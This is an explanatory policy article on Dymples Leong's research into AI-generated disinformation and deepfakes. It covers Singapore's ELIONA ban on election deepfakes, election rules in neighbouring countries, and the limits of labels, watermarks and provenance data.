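# Dymples Leong's policy recommendations against AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes

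## Leong's commentaries and the threat they describe

Dymples Leong researches disinformation and influence campaigns at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), a unit of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Since 2022 Leong has published a book chapter, commentaries and policy reports on how states and other groups use artificial intelligence to produce false images, video and news, and on what governments and the public can do about it. Much of this writing describes laws that governments have passed or proposed. Leong's own recommendations are fewer, and most concern public education.

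A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to realistically show something that did not happen. A shallowfake is misleading media made without AI, such as a real clip that has been slowed down or an old photograph with a false caption. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others, while misinformation is false content that people spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or other group to shape public opinion. Such an operation may use deepfakes, but it can also rely entirely on stolen photographs and human writers. Many deepfakes are instead jokes, advertisements or training videos.

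### Post and writings

Leong has a business degree in marketing and management. RSIS's November 2023 staff profile, *Ms Dymples Leong*, lists behavioural insights, social media and strategic communications as areas of expertise. The earliest publications on the profile, from 2015, cover Islamic State's use of Telegram and the group's appeal to women in Western countries. Leong was surveying government responses to fake news by 2018 and to foreign interference by 2020.

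Leong next wrote about deepfakes, in a chapter on disinformation in Asia for *Deep Fakes*, a Routledge volume edited by Michael Filimowicz (Leong, 2022). Leong thought deepfakes were especially worrying in Asia because its populations are multi-ethnic and multi-religious. *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia*, a short commentary published a year later in the magazine The Diplomat, contains the fullest version of the argument (Leong, 2023).

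In October 2024 Leong and Benjamin Ang, the head of CENS, turned to websites that pose as local news outlets. In *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns*, Ang and Leong (2024) traced one network to Haixun, a public relations company in Shanghai. They examined a single site more closely in *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy* (2024) and made the policy case in a commentary, *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore* (2024). In June 2025, when Leong was an Associate Research Fellow at CENS, Leong and Ang (2025) published a follow-up, *Blocked but Not Gone*. Leong also co-edits the reports on the centre's annual disinformation conference, including Tan, Prada and colleagues (2025) and Wong, Tan and colleagues (2026), but the views in them are those of the speakers.

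Leong may also have written *What Taylor Swift taught the world on the risks of AI-generated images*, which appeared in September 2024 in The Interpreter, the daily magazine of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. RSIS's *Centre Staff Publications* includes the article without naming an author. Leong had written for The Interpreter in 2020, but that only makes Leong a plausible author.

### The argument from Wolf News

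In late 2022 Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, found videos from Wolf News, a fictional news outlet whose anchors were AI avatars. The videos promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, with items on gun violence in the United States and on why the world economy needed Chinese-American cooperation to recover from COVID-19. In a commentary that the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, Leong acknowledges that the anchors spoke jerkily, the English scripts were full of grammatical errors, and few people watched, since the campaign relied on its own fake accounts to spread the clips.

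Investigators had seen AI-generated faces before Wolf News. In 2019, Facebook removed a network of 900 pages with ties to the American publisher Epoch Media Group. The people running its accounts, mostly in Vietnam, used generated profile photos to pose as Americans. Leong considered Wolf News different because a state-aligned campaign had generated its presenters using a commercial product. The avatars came from Synthesia, a company that sells this kind of video to ordinary businesses.

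Leong argued that although avatar companies mostly serve entertainment and corporate training, propagandists can use the same services without needing actors or engineers. If the market keeps growing, some firms could specialise in deepfakes for hire and offer clients, state-backed or not, a suite of tools for disinformation campaigns. Language models such as GPT would make the product more convincing. A language model could fix Wolf News's bad English, for example. Leong also thought disinformation was spreading partly because regulators had not made clear what AI tools may be used for. When asked about the videos, Synthesia's chief executive called for clearer rules.

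Leong's argument is weakest where it moves from cheap production to effective propaganda. Better avatars and scripts would have fixed everything wrong with Wolf News except its lack of an audience. Leong concedes that earlier pro-China campaigns had little success, and forecasts only what "could" happen. The commentary also cites a finding that pornography made up 96 per cent of deepfake videos online in 2019, which means political deepfakes were at most a small share. The typical victim at that time was a woman whose face someone had put on another body.

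### Two Asian cases

Leong's main example of a political deepfake in Asia comes from the 2020 Legislative Assembly election in Delhi. Manipulated videos of Manoj Tiwari, a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, went out to 5,700 WhatsApp groups in and around the city and, by Leong's figures, reached about 15 million people. These numbers are hard to reconcile because WhatsApp capped groups at 256 members in 2020, so 5,700 full groups would have held fewer than 1.5 million people. The larger figure must include a great deal of forwarding or be an estimate of potential reach. Either way, it is a count of people who may have received a video and doesn't show how many watched it and changed their minds.

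The other case is much smaller and more informative about technique. A cluster of 14 fake Twitter accounts promoted Chinese 5G equipment in Belgium, each with an AI-generated face as its profile picture. Investigators can normally run a suspicious account's picture through an image search and find the real person it was taken from. That fails with a face from a generative adversarial network, because the person never existed. In these systems, one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real photographs, so the first gets steadily better at fooling the second. The operators used the faces to keep the accounts running, so on this point Leong's worry seems well founded even if no individual deepfake ever convinces anyone of anything.

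### Distrust of genuine footage

The Interpreter piece focuses more on a second kind of harm. It opens with fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that Donald Trump posted on 18 August 2024 to suggest that she had endorsed his presidential campaign. DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) also recounts the incident. Viewers could tell the images were fake from the glossy faces and frozen smiles. Swift later endorsed Kamala Harris and cited the fakes as a reason for speaking up.

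This deception failed, but Leong is concerned about what happens as such episodes accumulate. People who know that anyone can fabricate a video have a reason to doubt every video, even real ones. A politician recorded saying something damaging can call the recording a deepfake, and supporters can believe it without being unreasonable. This harm doesn't require a skilled forger, and it grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes. That is a difficulty for anyone whose main remedy is raising public awareness, because a campaign that teaches people only to be suspicious could make the problem worse.

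The piece's most dramatic example is Gabon, where, according to the Lowy Institute text, misinformation about an alleged deepfake "resulted in an attempted coup". This claims too much. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed largely out of public view until a stiff New Year video address, which some opponents called a deepfake. Nobody has shown that it was one. When soldiers tried to seize power on 7 January 2019, their leader did cite the address, but as grounds for doubting that Bongo was fit to govern, and a viewer could draw that conclusion from a perfectly genuine video. The rumour may have fed the suspicion around Bongo. The illness and the months of official evasion would have caused plenty of suspicion without it. (The piece is loose elsewhere too: it dates to February 2024 the fake audio that preceded Slovakia's parliamentary election, which took place in September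 2023.)

### How the 2023 forecast has held up

Leong was right about the tools. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu judged that generated faces, voices and full-body performances had advanced well beyond what many experts expected, and that they now reliably fool non-expert viewers on social media and low-resolution video calls. The tools have also become much cheaper. A fake call in Joe Biden's voice, which discouraged New Hampshire voters from taking part in the January 2024 primary, cost US$150 to produce, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*. By late 2025, CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* described hyperrealistic tools as available to the public "at virtually no cost". This goes further than Leong predicted, and may have undercut the part of the prediction about deepfake-for-hire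 firms, since few clients need one if they can do the work themselves.

Use also seems to have grown, though the evidence for this is weaker. RSIS's *CENS Closed Door Roundtable on How Can Artificial Intelligence AI Be Used* describes influence operations as more frequent and more sophisticated, and mentions a steady rise in the coordinated campaigns that platforms report. AI-generated Chinese-language videos are spreading misleading claims about Singapore, according to RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026). But CIVICUS found that generative AI had made existing ways of targeting particular voters cheaper but had not added new ones.

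Some of the best evidence on how much attention AI-generated disinformation attracts comes from Leong's later work. Ang and Leong compared four websites that carried Singapore news. One, Alamak.io, named no owner and few authors, ran no advertisements, and shared an internet address with a Russian communications agency. Detection software rated four of its articles as 97 or 98 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but such software makes mistakes, so the scores are not proof. The site drew about 2,700 visits a month, compared with 7.4 million for Mothership, a popular Singapore outlet. Ang and Leong found no clear evidence that anyone had used Alamak.io to manipulate opinion.

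Ang and Leong thought the site dangerous despite its low traffic, because it could be used for information laundering. An operator fills a site with harmless stories copied from elsewhere (or, now, written by AI) so that search engines index it as an ordinary news outlet. Later the operator adds a false story. News aggregators and social media users pick it up, bots amplify it, and readers see it without knowing where it came from. On this view, a site can be dangerous while it has few readers, because the operator draws an audience only when one is wanted. Ang and Leong compare such sites to "stores of digital ammunition". The mechanism is real, and they cite Russian operations that worked this way. But the argument is hard to refute for any particular site, because even a site that nobody reads counts as a threat based on what it might do later.

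The Singapore government took the same view. On 22 October 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ten Inauthentic Websites Blocked for Potential Threat of Being Used to Mount* (2024) announced that internet providers would have to block Alamak.io and nine other sites. The Free Press Journal's *Singapore Disables 10 Inauthentic Websites To Combat Hostile Information Campaigns* reported that some of the sites carried AI-generated content about Singapore. Three days after the announcement, someone created Asianews.io. Leong and Ang found that it shared an internet address and a web-analytics account with Alamak.io, and that its oldest article was dated 19 months before the site existed. They still counted the block as a partial success, because the new site covered Southeast Asia in general rather than targeting Singapore directly. In April 2026 the authorities blocked six more sites, according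 to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks six suspected foreign-linked websites posing as local news outlets* (2026).

Other fakes did find an audience. A deepfake of Indonesia's late president Suharto gained more than 4.7 million views on X during the country's 2024 election. By the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's count, a fake recording of Harris's voice was viewed more than 128 million times after Elon Musk reposted it without saying that its maker had called it parody. Musk's following gave that clip an audience that no avatar service could have given Wolf News. Leong's 2023 argument deals mainly with who can make a deepfake, and much less with who will share it. Visits and views are poor measures of persuasion, so none of these cases establishes how much the fakes changed opinion.

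### What Leong recommends and what Leong reports

The 2023 commentary discusses a good deal of legislation but recommends almost none of it. Leong describes the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would require creators to disclose deepfakes, and Chinese rules that prohibit harmful deepfakes and require labels on the rest, but does not ask any other country to copy them. Leong instead calls for public education, including training in how to judge images. The Interpreter piece is similar. Its author reports a ban on election deepfakes in South Korea and a proposed one in Singapore, then asks readers to check what they see.

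Leong goes further into law when she discusses fake news sites. Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, known as FICA, lets a minister block online activity already carried out by someone suspected of acting for a foreign principal. A site that has published only harmless stories has not yet done anything the law covers. The minister can also act in advance, but only against a person who is preparing such activity, which is hard to establish when nobody knows who owns the site. This is why the government used the older Broadcasting Act in 2024. Ang and Leong suggest that it "may be necessary" to strengthen FICA's investigative powers, and perhaps to adjust the thresholds for using it. They warn that too low a threshold could catch innocent websites, and that the law would work less well if the public came to think it was open to abuse.

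| Measure | Text | Leong's position |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure or labelling of deepfakes (EU, China) | Leong, March 2023 | Reports |
| Prohibition of harmful deepfakes (China) | Leong, March 2023 | Reports |
| Clearer rules on the use of AI tools | Leong, March 2023 | Reports Synthesia's call; criticises the lack of clarity but proposes no rule |
| Public education, including visual literacy | Leong, March 2023 | Recommends |
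| Bans on deepfakes in elections (South Korea, Singapore) | Lowy Institute, September 2024 | Author reports; Leong's authorship unconfirmed |
| Checking sources, intentions and context | Lowy Institute, September 2024 | Author recommends; Leong's authorship unconfirmed |
| Blocking fake news sites before they spread disinformation | Ang and Leong, commentary, October 2024 | Endorses |
| Stronger investigative powers under FICA, and forensic tools | Ang and Leong, policy report, October 2024 | Suggests, with reservations |
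| Publicising the tactics of fake news sites | Ang and Leong, policy report, October 2024 | Recommends |
| Continued public vigilance after a block | Leong and Ang, June 2025 | Recommends |

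## Singapore's ban on election deepfakes and its neighbours' election rules

The Lowy Institute's Interpreter piece cites two election measures, South Korea's ban on deepfakes in the 90 days before an election and a bill then before Singapore's Parliament. It presents both as ways to reduce the risk, alongside the public's own efforts, but doesn't argue for either ban or discuss how to draft one. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) introduced the Singapore bill, and Parliament passed it unanimously in October 2024 as the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA.

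### What the ban covers

Under Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), a person commits an offence by publishing content in Singapore during an election period if all of these conditions hold:

- The content is or includes online election advertising, and the person knows or ought to know this. Singapore law defines such advertising as online material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a candidate or party.
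- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something, in sound, pictures or both.
- The candidate did not in fact say or do it.
- The depiction is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.
- Someone made the depiction at least partly with digitally generated or altered content.

The last condition does not require AI. Josephine Teo, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, listed Photoshop, dubbing and splicing among the techniques it covers. ELIONA therefore bans some shallowfakes too. A genuine photograph with a false caption seems to fall outside the ban, because nobody has altered the picture.

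The ban can cover small edits. One of the bill's illustrations is a video that adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate spoke without pausing. In another, a candidate promised public housing "on this land" while standing on a vacant plot, and the edited video shows the candidate making the promise at a temple. Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, added that the ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, and that sharing or reposting a banned clip counts as publishing it. Someone who shares a clip has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was false. Private messages and reports by authorised news agencies are exempt.

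Suppose someone posts an AI-generated video of a candidate at a well-known rally site, promising to double the sales tax in a speech the candidate never gave. The video would meet every condition of the ban, even if it were labelled "made with AI". Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, explained that viewers may miss a label and that people can remove it before passing the clip on.

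A cartoon of the same candidate with an enormous head, making the same promise, is legal because nobody would mistake it for a recording. But the bill covers audio on its own, so a cartoon that speaks in a convincing clone of the candidate's voice could presumably still break the law.

Whether ELIONA covers genuine footage with an AI voice-over depends on whose voice viewers think they are hearing. If a synthetic narrator talks over real pictures of a candidate visiting a market, the clip shows only what the candidate really did. ELIONA doesn't apply, even if the narration contains false claims about the candidate's record, though POFMA, Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods, might. If the voice imitates the candidate's, ELIONA applies because the candidate seems to say something they didn't say.

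### Timing, orders and penalties

The ban starts when the writ of election is issued and ends when polling closes. Before nomination day, it protects only people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. Parties that want to keep their line-ups secret can pay the deposit and withhold consent, but then their candidates have no protection until nomination. After that, the ban covers all candidates.

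The Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, can enforce the ban by ordering a person to take content down or ordering a platform or internet provider to block it in Singapore. Normally a candidate asks for the order and declares, on an online form, that the depiction is false. Officials then examine the clip with detection software, including AlchemiX, which compares a suspect video with recordings of the speaker's real voice. The Returning Officer can also act without a declaration if the facts are widely known or the government has reliable evidence. Teo expected people and companies to comply within hours of an order.

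The law relies on a candidate's declaration because the government often can't know what the candidate said, especially in private. But a candidate could abuse this by disowning a damaging but genuine recording. The Interpreter piece describes the same problem of distrust, but here a legal power could back the false denial. The two safeguards are the technical check and the penalty for lying, which can include losing a seat in Parliament.

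| Who | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Publishing a banned clip | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Social media company | Failing to follow an order without reasonable excuse | S$1 million fine |
| Anyone else | Failing to follow an order without reasonable excuse | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Candidate | Knowingly making a false or misleading declaration | S$2,000 fine, disqualification from election, possible loss of a seat already won |

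Some members of Parliament doubted that a S$1 million fine would worry a large platform. Teo replied that other Singapore laws set similar fines, and that a conviction would damage a company's reputation. The damage to reputation probably matters more, because the fine is trivial for a company the size of Meta.

### The May 2025 general election

ELIONA came into force on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*. The ban lasted 19 days, from the writ on 15 April to Singapore's vote on 3 May.

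*Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (The Week, 2025) summarises a count of AI-generated election videos by reporters at the broadcaster CNA. They found 73 in the first five of those days, all on TikTok, compared with 64 in the whole of the preceding month, a rise from about two a day to about 15. Eleven of the 73 contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates and so might have been illegal. The number is 27 if it includes videos that combined genuine footage of prospective candidates with AI avatars or synthetic voice-overs.

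The figure of 11 probably overstates the number of offences within this sample. Some videos put politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume, and are hard to mistake for news. The most widely circulated one, with more than 70,000 plays, paired an AI-generated portrait of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong with a synthetic voice speaking Thai. Its caption correctly stated that Parliament had been dissolved, and the video had no obvious target to help or harm. But the count excludes fakes that the reporters didn't find, or any that spread in private chats.

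The government did issue orders during the campaign, but the ones it announced concerned ordinary posts by identifiable people, not deepfakes. On 25 April the Ministry of Home Affairs, or MHA (2025), and the Elections Department said that Meta had received orders to block several Facebook posts by foreigners. In one, the treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party PAS supported a candidate. In another, which a PAS youth leader had reposted, an Australian who had given up Singapore citizenship accused Malay-Muslim members of Parliament of failing their community. ELIONA still mattered, because a less noticed clause of the same bill had extended the Returning Officer's power to issue such orders to cover election advertising by foreigners.

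Officials had promised to tell the public about any orders against banned deepfakes. In *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, Teo (2025) reviewed the election in July without mentioning any. She said Singapore had seen no surge in malicious synthetic content, and people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voice-overs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the government made no orders under the deepfake ban. There were also reports of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts aimed at different parties. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that it had made no removal requests over these accounts. It said it had worked with Meta on an investigation, after which Meta acted against some of the accounts under its own rules.

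Voters gave a similar account. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,071 citizens in the weeks after polling, in which 64.3 per cent said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election. Soon and colleagues suggest that there may have been little abuse, that ELIONA may have deterred people, or that respondents may have failed to recognise fakes.

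The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Deterrence is particularly hard to test, since jokes were legal all along and nobody knows how many serious fakes would have appeared without the law. Failed recognition is plausible, because although 53.4 per cent of respondents were confident that they could spot AI-manipulated content, only one person in four could tell deepfakes from legitimate videos in a separate survey by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that Teo cited. The quiet election is therefore weak evidence that the ban works, although it counts against the fear that a ban would lead to mass takedowns.

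### The free-expression objection

ELIONA lets officials remove political speech when it matters most. They might mistake satire for deception, or treat the governing party's critics more harshly than its supporters. Every party in Parliament supported the bill, so members raised these concerns as questions. They asked what would happen to memes, how the government would ensure impartiality, and what people could do about a wrongful takedown.

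Teo's main answer was that the ban is narrow. The ministry had considered but rejected a temporary ban on all political deepfakes, because it saw nothing wrong with uses of AI such as improving the background of a campaign video. Satire is allowed as long as it doesn't mislead people about what a candidate said or did. Officials apply the same criteria to every party and don't assess whether a fake helps or hurts the person it depicts. Someone who thinks an order is wrong can take evidence to the Returning Officer and then ask the courts to review the decision.

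This answer seems good for cartoons but weaker for realistic satire. Teo reassured members that a reasonable person can tell caricature from fact. But the bill's test is whether *some* members of the public would reasonably believe the clip, and Teo explained it by pointing to residents who had fallen for fake investment advice from the prime minister. A parody good enough to fool a few such people could be illegal, even if its maker labels it. The government does have a reason to be strict about this, because labels can be lost when clips are shared, as happened when Musk reposted a fake Harris recording without its parody label.

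Appeals are a bigger weakness. A satirist whose video is removed a week before polling is unlikely to get a court ruling before the vote, and a later ruling would restore the video too late to matter. The enforcing agency is also not independent of the government. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which issued the April 2025 orders to Meta as Assistant Returning Officer, is a statutory board under Teo's ministry, and Teo was a candidate in that election. Prompt publication of every order, with reasons, is therefore more important than the government's general assurances, although none of this shows that officials acted unfairly.

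In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, He Ting Ru (2024) supported the bill for the opposition Workers' Party but questioned its exemptions for news agencies and private communication. According to Teo, He Ting Ru opposed letting news outlets reproduce banned clips at all. Teo replied that outlets already show images from scams to warn people about them. But the exemption covers only authorised agencies, so a blogger who debunks a fake by showing it would have to argue that the post isn't election advertising.

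The foreign laws that Teo cited as precedents included a California law requiring large platforms to block deceptive deepfakes of candidates before elections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down that law because it conflicted with a federal statute protecting platforms, and struck down a companion law on free-speech grounds. American courts protect political speech unusually strongly, so the rulings are weak evidence of how Singapore's judges would decide. They suggest, however, that few democracies could simply copy ELIONA.

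### People and periods outside the ban

As the 2025 election approached, a deepfake showed Halimah Yacob, Singapore's president until 2023, criticising the government. Iau reports in *Singapore ex-president Halimah Yacob to file police report over anti-government deepfake video* that Halimah said she would file a police report. ELIONA would not have covered this clip even during the campaign, because Halimah was not a candidate. For the same reason, it would not cover an invented endorsement from a singer or the manipulated videos of Bollywood stars that spread during India's 2024 election.

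Members of Parliament raised this gap in the debate. Teo asked how influential a person would have to be to deserve protection, and who would decide. This is a fair objection if the law must list protected people in advance, but a less convincing reason to protect only candidates, since a law could cover realistic fakes of any real person in election advertising without measuring anyone's influence. Such a law would restrict much more speech and give officials many more declarations to check. Teo also declined to cover indirect attacks, such as an AI-generated podcast about a candidate's past, arguing that audiences are more sceptical of hearsay than of apparent footage.

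Even politicians can fall outside the ban. Heng Swee Keat was one of the ministers in CNA's collection of videos, but ELIONA no longer protected him once he announced on nomination day that he would not stand.

The ban's other gap is the short period it covers. *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?* (Siew, 2025) described two fakes that appeared before the writ was issued. In one, a TikTok video, Singapore's late founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, climbs out of a grave. In the other, the opposition politician Chee Soon Juan squares up to Wong in public. The Lee video could never have met the ban's conditions, because Lee was not a candidate and the scene was not realistic. The clip of Chee and Wong might have met them if someone had posted it a few weeks later.

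In Soon and colleagues' survey, 32.1 per cent of voters had decided whom to support before the election was called, so ELIONA could do nothing about any fakes that influenced them. But about a quarter decided on polling day or the day before, when a candidate has almost no time to reply. This supports the government's decision to concentrate on the campaign. Some members wanted a longer ban, but Teo answered that a ban can't begin a fixed number of days before an election whose date nobody knows yet.

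Between elections the government has to rely on general laws such as POFMA, which MDDI (2026) confirmed can apply to deepfakes. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) describes a fabricated video of Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong making inflammatory remarks about China, which circulated on an encrypted messaging service in June 2025, a month after the vote. ELIONA would have been hard to apply to the video even during an election, because it exempts private messages. Large groups that anyone can join don't count as private, but a fake that people forward between family chats probably stays exempt however widely it spreads.

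### South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines

South Korea's ban is broader and longer than Singapore's. According to Teo, it covers all campaign videos that use AI-generated content in the 90 days before an election, so officials don't need to establish whether a candidate said the words. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about S$49,000. Singapore Law Watch's *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods* reports that the authorities caught 129 deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February 2024. The total had reached 388 by October 2024. These figures show that South Korea enforced its ban, but not that the ban stopped much deception, because a harmless AI-generated campaign video can also break the rule.

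Indonesia's General Elections Commission issued no AI rules for the February 2024 election, and candidates and parties used the technology openly. Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, campaigned with a cuddly AI-generated cartoon of himself, which would also have been legal under ELIONA. *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* records that the Suharto deepfake endorsed candidates of the Golkar party. A deputy chairman of Golkar had posted it and disclosed that it was made with AI. Singapore's ban would not have covered this deepfake either, because Suharto was dead and not a candidate. The ban probably would have covered a doctored audio clip, which Teo described in 2025, of a presidential candidate and a senior party figure arguing over poll numbers.

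In January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the pictures candidates use to present themselves in campaigns must be original and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. The ruling addresses candidates who mislead voters about themselves, whereas Singapore explicitly allows beauty filters. It does little about fakes made by opponents or anonymous accounts, and it leaves the election authorities to define "excessive".

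In September 2024, the Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) issued Resolution No. 11064 for the May 2025 elections. It required candidates and parties to register their official social media accounts and disclose any use of AI in campaign material. It also prohibited the use of deepfakes to spread disinformation and made violations an election offence. Disclosure rules like this work best on registered candidates, who risk prosecution if they hide their use of AI, and are less effective against people who make fakes anonymously and have not registered.

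Anonymous fakes seem to have been a large part of the problem. Vera Files' *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race* analysed 11 deepfakes from the election season. Ten had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video. Some imitated news presenters, and some promoted scams. Eleven cases can't show whether Comelec's rules reduced the total. Vera Files found that deepfake use had risen but that shallowfakes were still more common. ELIONA looks better designed for shallowfakes than a rule limited to AI, since it covers a deceptively spliced video of a candidate whatever software the editor used.

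## Labels, provenance and the duties of platforms

Singapore's ban on election deepfakes ends when the polls close, but people post fake videos all year. Leong's 2023 commentary touches on rules that would apply at any time to companies that sell deepfake tools and people who use them.

### How far Leong's argument goes

Leong criticised the unclear rules on AI tools and wrote that the growth of commercial deepfake services "raises concerns about the moderation of deepfake technology services". Presumably this means that a company such as Synthesia, whose avatars read the Wolf News scripts, should check what its customers make. Leong did not say what the checks should be or who should enforce them.

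Leong only describes the European and Chinese labelling rules. The text reproduced in the AI Incident Database mentions one other Chinese requirement, that the company must know who appears in a deepfake. Leong begins the next paragraph by saying that public education "could also help". The "also" suggests that Leong expected disclosure rules to do some good, but it is not a recommendation. Leong's later proposals, made with Ang, concern fake news sites.

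Others in Singapore have asked for more. Haciyakupoglu and Rao (2024), in *Singapore Battles Against Deepfakes, Consent, and Digital Harms in the AI Age*, a commentary for The Diplomat, called for a wider discussion of the duties of AI developers and deepfake services to the public. Haciyakupoglu is a colleague of Leong's at RSIS. Researchers writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy made a more specific proposal in 2024, to expand the ELIONA bill so that voters would learn more about where content came from. They pointed to Brazil, where the courts require campaigns to label AI-generated material.

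### Labels, watermarks and signed records

A visible label is an on-screen notice, such as "AI-generated". The uploader, the platform or the AI tool can add it, and viewers can read it without special software.

A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself. The generator makes changes to the pixels or audio that are too small for people to notice but that matching software can detect. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive some compression and cropping.

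Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the AI tool records what made the clip and when, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the right software can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the clip or the record. But anyone can delete the record, and the clip then has no provenance data, like a video from an old phone.

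A signature shows who signed a video's record and that the content hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show that the video is truthful.

### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses a commercial generator that follows C2PA to make a video of an invented newsreader announcing that a Singapore minister has resigned. The file has a signed record of its origin and perhaps a watermark. Its maker then trims it and adds Mandarin subtitles in an editing app. If the app doesn't support C2PA, the exported copy has no valid record, and neither does a screen recording. The watermark may survive the edits and the screen recording, though heavy editing or a pass through another AI model can destroy it.

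Provenance data can also be lost at upload. Platforms convert videos into their own formats and often discard attached data in the process, so a platform has to check for provenance data before converting the file. It can read a watermark only if it has the matching detector. According to *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (Cole, 2026), TikTok checks for C2PA data, but its own invisible watermark covers only content made with TikTok's AI tools.

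Even when the signals arrive intact, the platform still has to tell viewers what they show. The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025) describes a test in which The Washington Post uploaded videos from OpenAI's Sora generator to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the content was artificial. YouTube had announced its disclosure policy in 2023, when The Straits Times reported that the notice would appear in the video's description panel. Many viewers never open that panel. If a viewer downloads the clip and forwards it on WhatsApp, the recipient won't see a label that the platform displayed around the video.

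These measures all depend on the generator adding a signal. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, points out in NUS Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?* that people can now make such fakes on an ordinary desktop computer, beyond the reach of any platform's safeguards. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the watermark and the provenance record. The platform then has to rely on the uploader to declare the video, which a propagandist won't do, or on software that estimates from the content whether it is AI-generated.

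That software misses a lot. By Cole's account, TikTok's automated systems caught 35 to 45 per cent of AI-generated content in late 2025. Cole concludes that the rest reached users without a label, but some uploaders label their own videos, so the unlabelled share may be smaller. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it had labelled more than 3 billion videos, but that figure doesn't measure how many should have been labelled.

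Another approach is to mark genuine material. Singapore's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) has worked with Adobe since 2024 on a provenance tool. Marketing-Interactive reports that its markers survive reposting but disappear if an unauthorised person alters the image. A doctored government photograph would therefore have no marker, like most other photographs online. The tool protects people only if they expect the marker on official material and notice when it is missing.

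### What labels do to belief and sharing

The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, tested labels in 2025. Cole reports that small labels laid over the content, like those TikTok uses, produced no statistically significant drop in how likely people were to believe or share synthetic posts. A full-screen notice that users had to dismiss before viewing did work. No major platform uses one, according to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026). This is unsurprising, since platforms sell users' attention and a screen that interrupts scrolling reduces it.

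Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and colleagues had more success using labels to reduce belief. In two experiments published in 2025, they showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tried reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. People in a survey probably look at a post more carefully than people scrolling through a feed, so the effect on belief may be smaller in practice.

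AI labels also affect how people judge true content. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. I think the main weakness of AI labels as a remedy for disinformation is that they show how content was made, when viewers mostly need to know whether it is true.

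Labels can also benefit the content that doesn't carry them. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues found that participants would have considered sharing 29.8 per cent of false headlines when none carried fact-check warnings. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for those but rose to 36.2 per cent for the rest. People apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect may differ in size for AI labels, but a platform that labels under half of its synthetic videos has reason to worry about it.

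Labels may also lose their meaning if they are overused. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, estimated in June 2026 that about 60 per cent of TikTok videos were AI-generated. If that is roughly right, most labels will be on harmless videos and viewers will learn to ignore them. One labelled TikTok video of a professor scolding a class for using ChatGPT had at least 6.3 million views. Stomp's *NUS prof lashes out at class for using ChatGPT in AI video* describes commenters supporting the lecturer and offering advice, although some may have been playing along.

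### Disclosure rules in the EU and China

The EU law that Leong described as a draft came into force in 2024. Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It also requires anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the result is artificial, though this duty is lighter for obvious satire and art and does not apply to private hobbyists.

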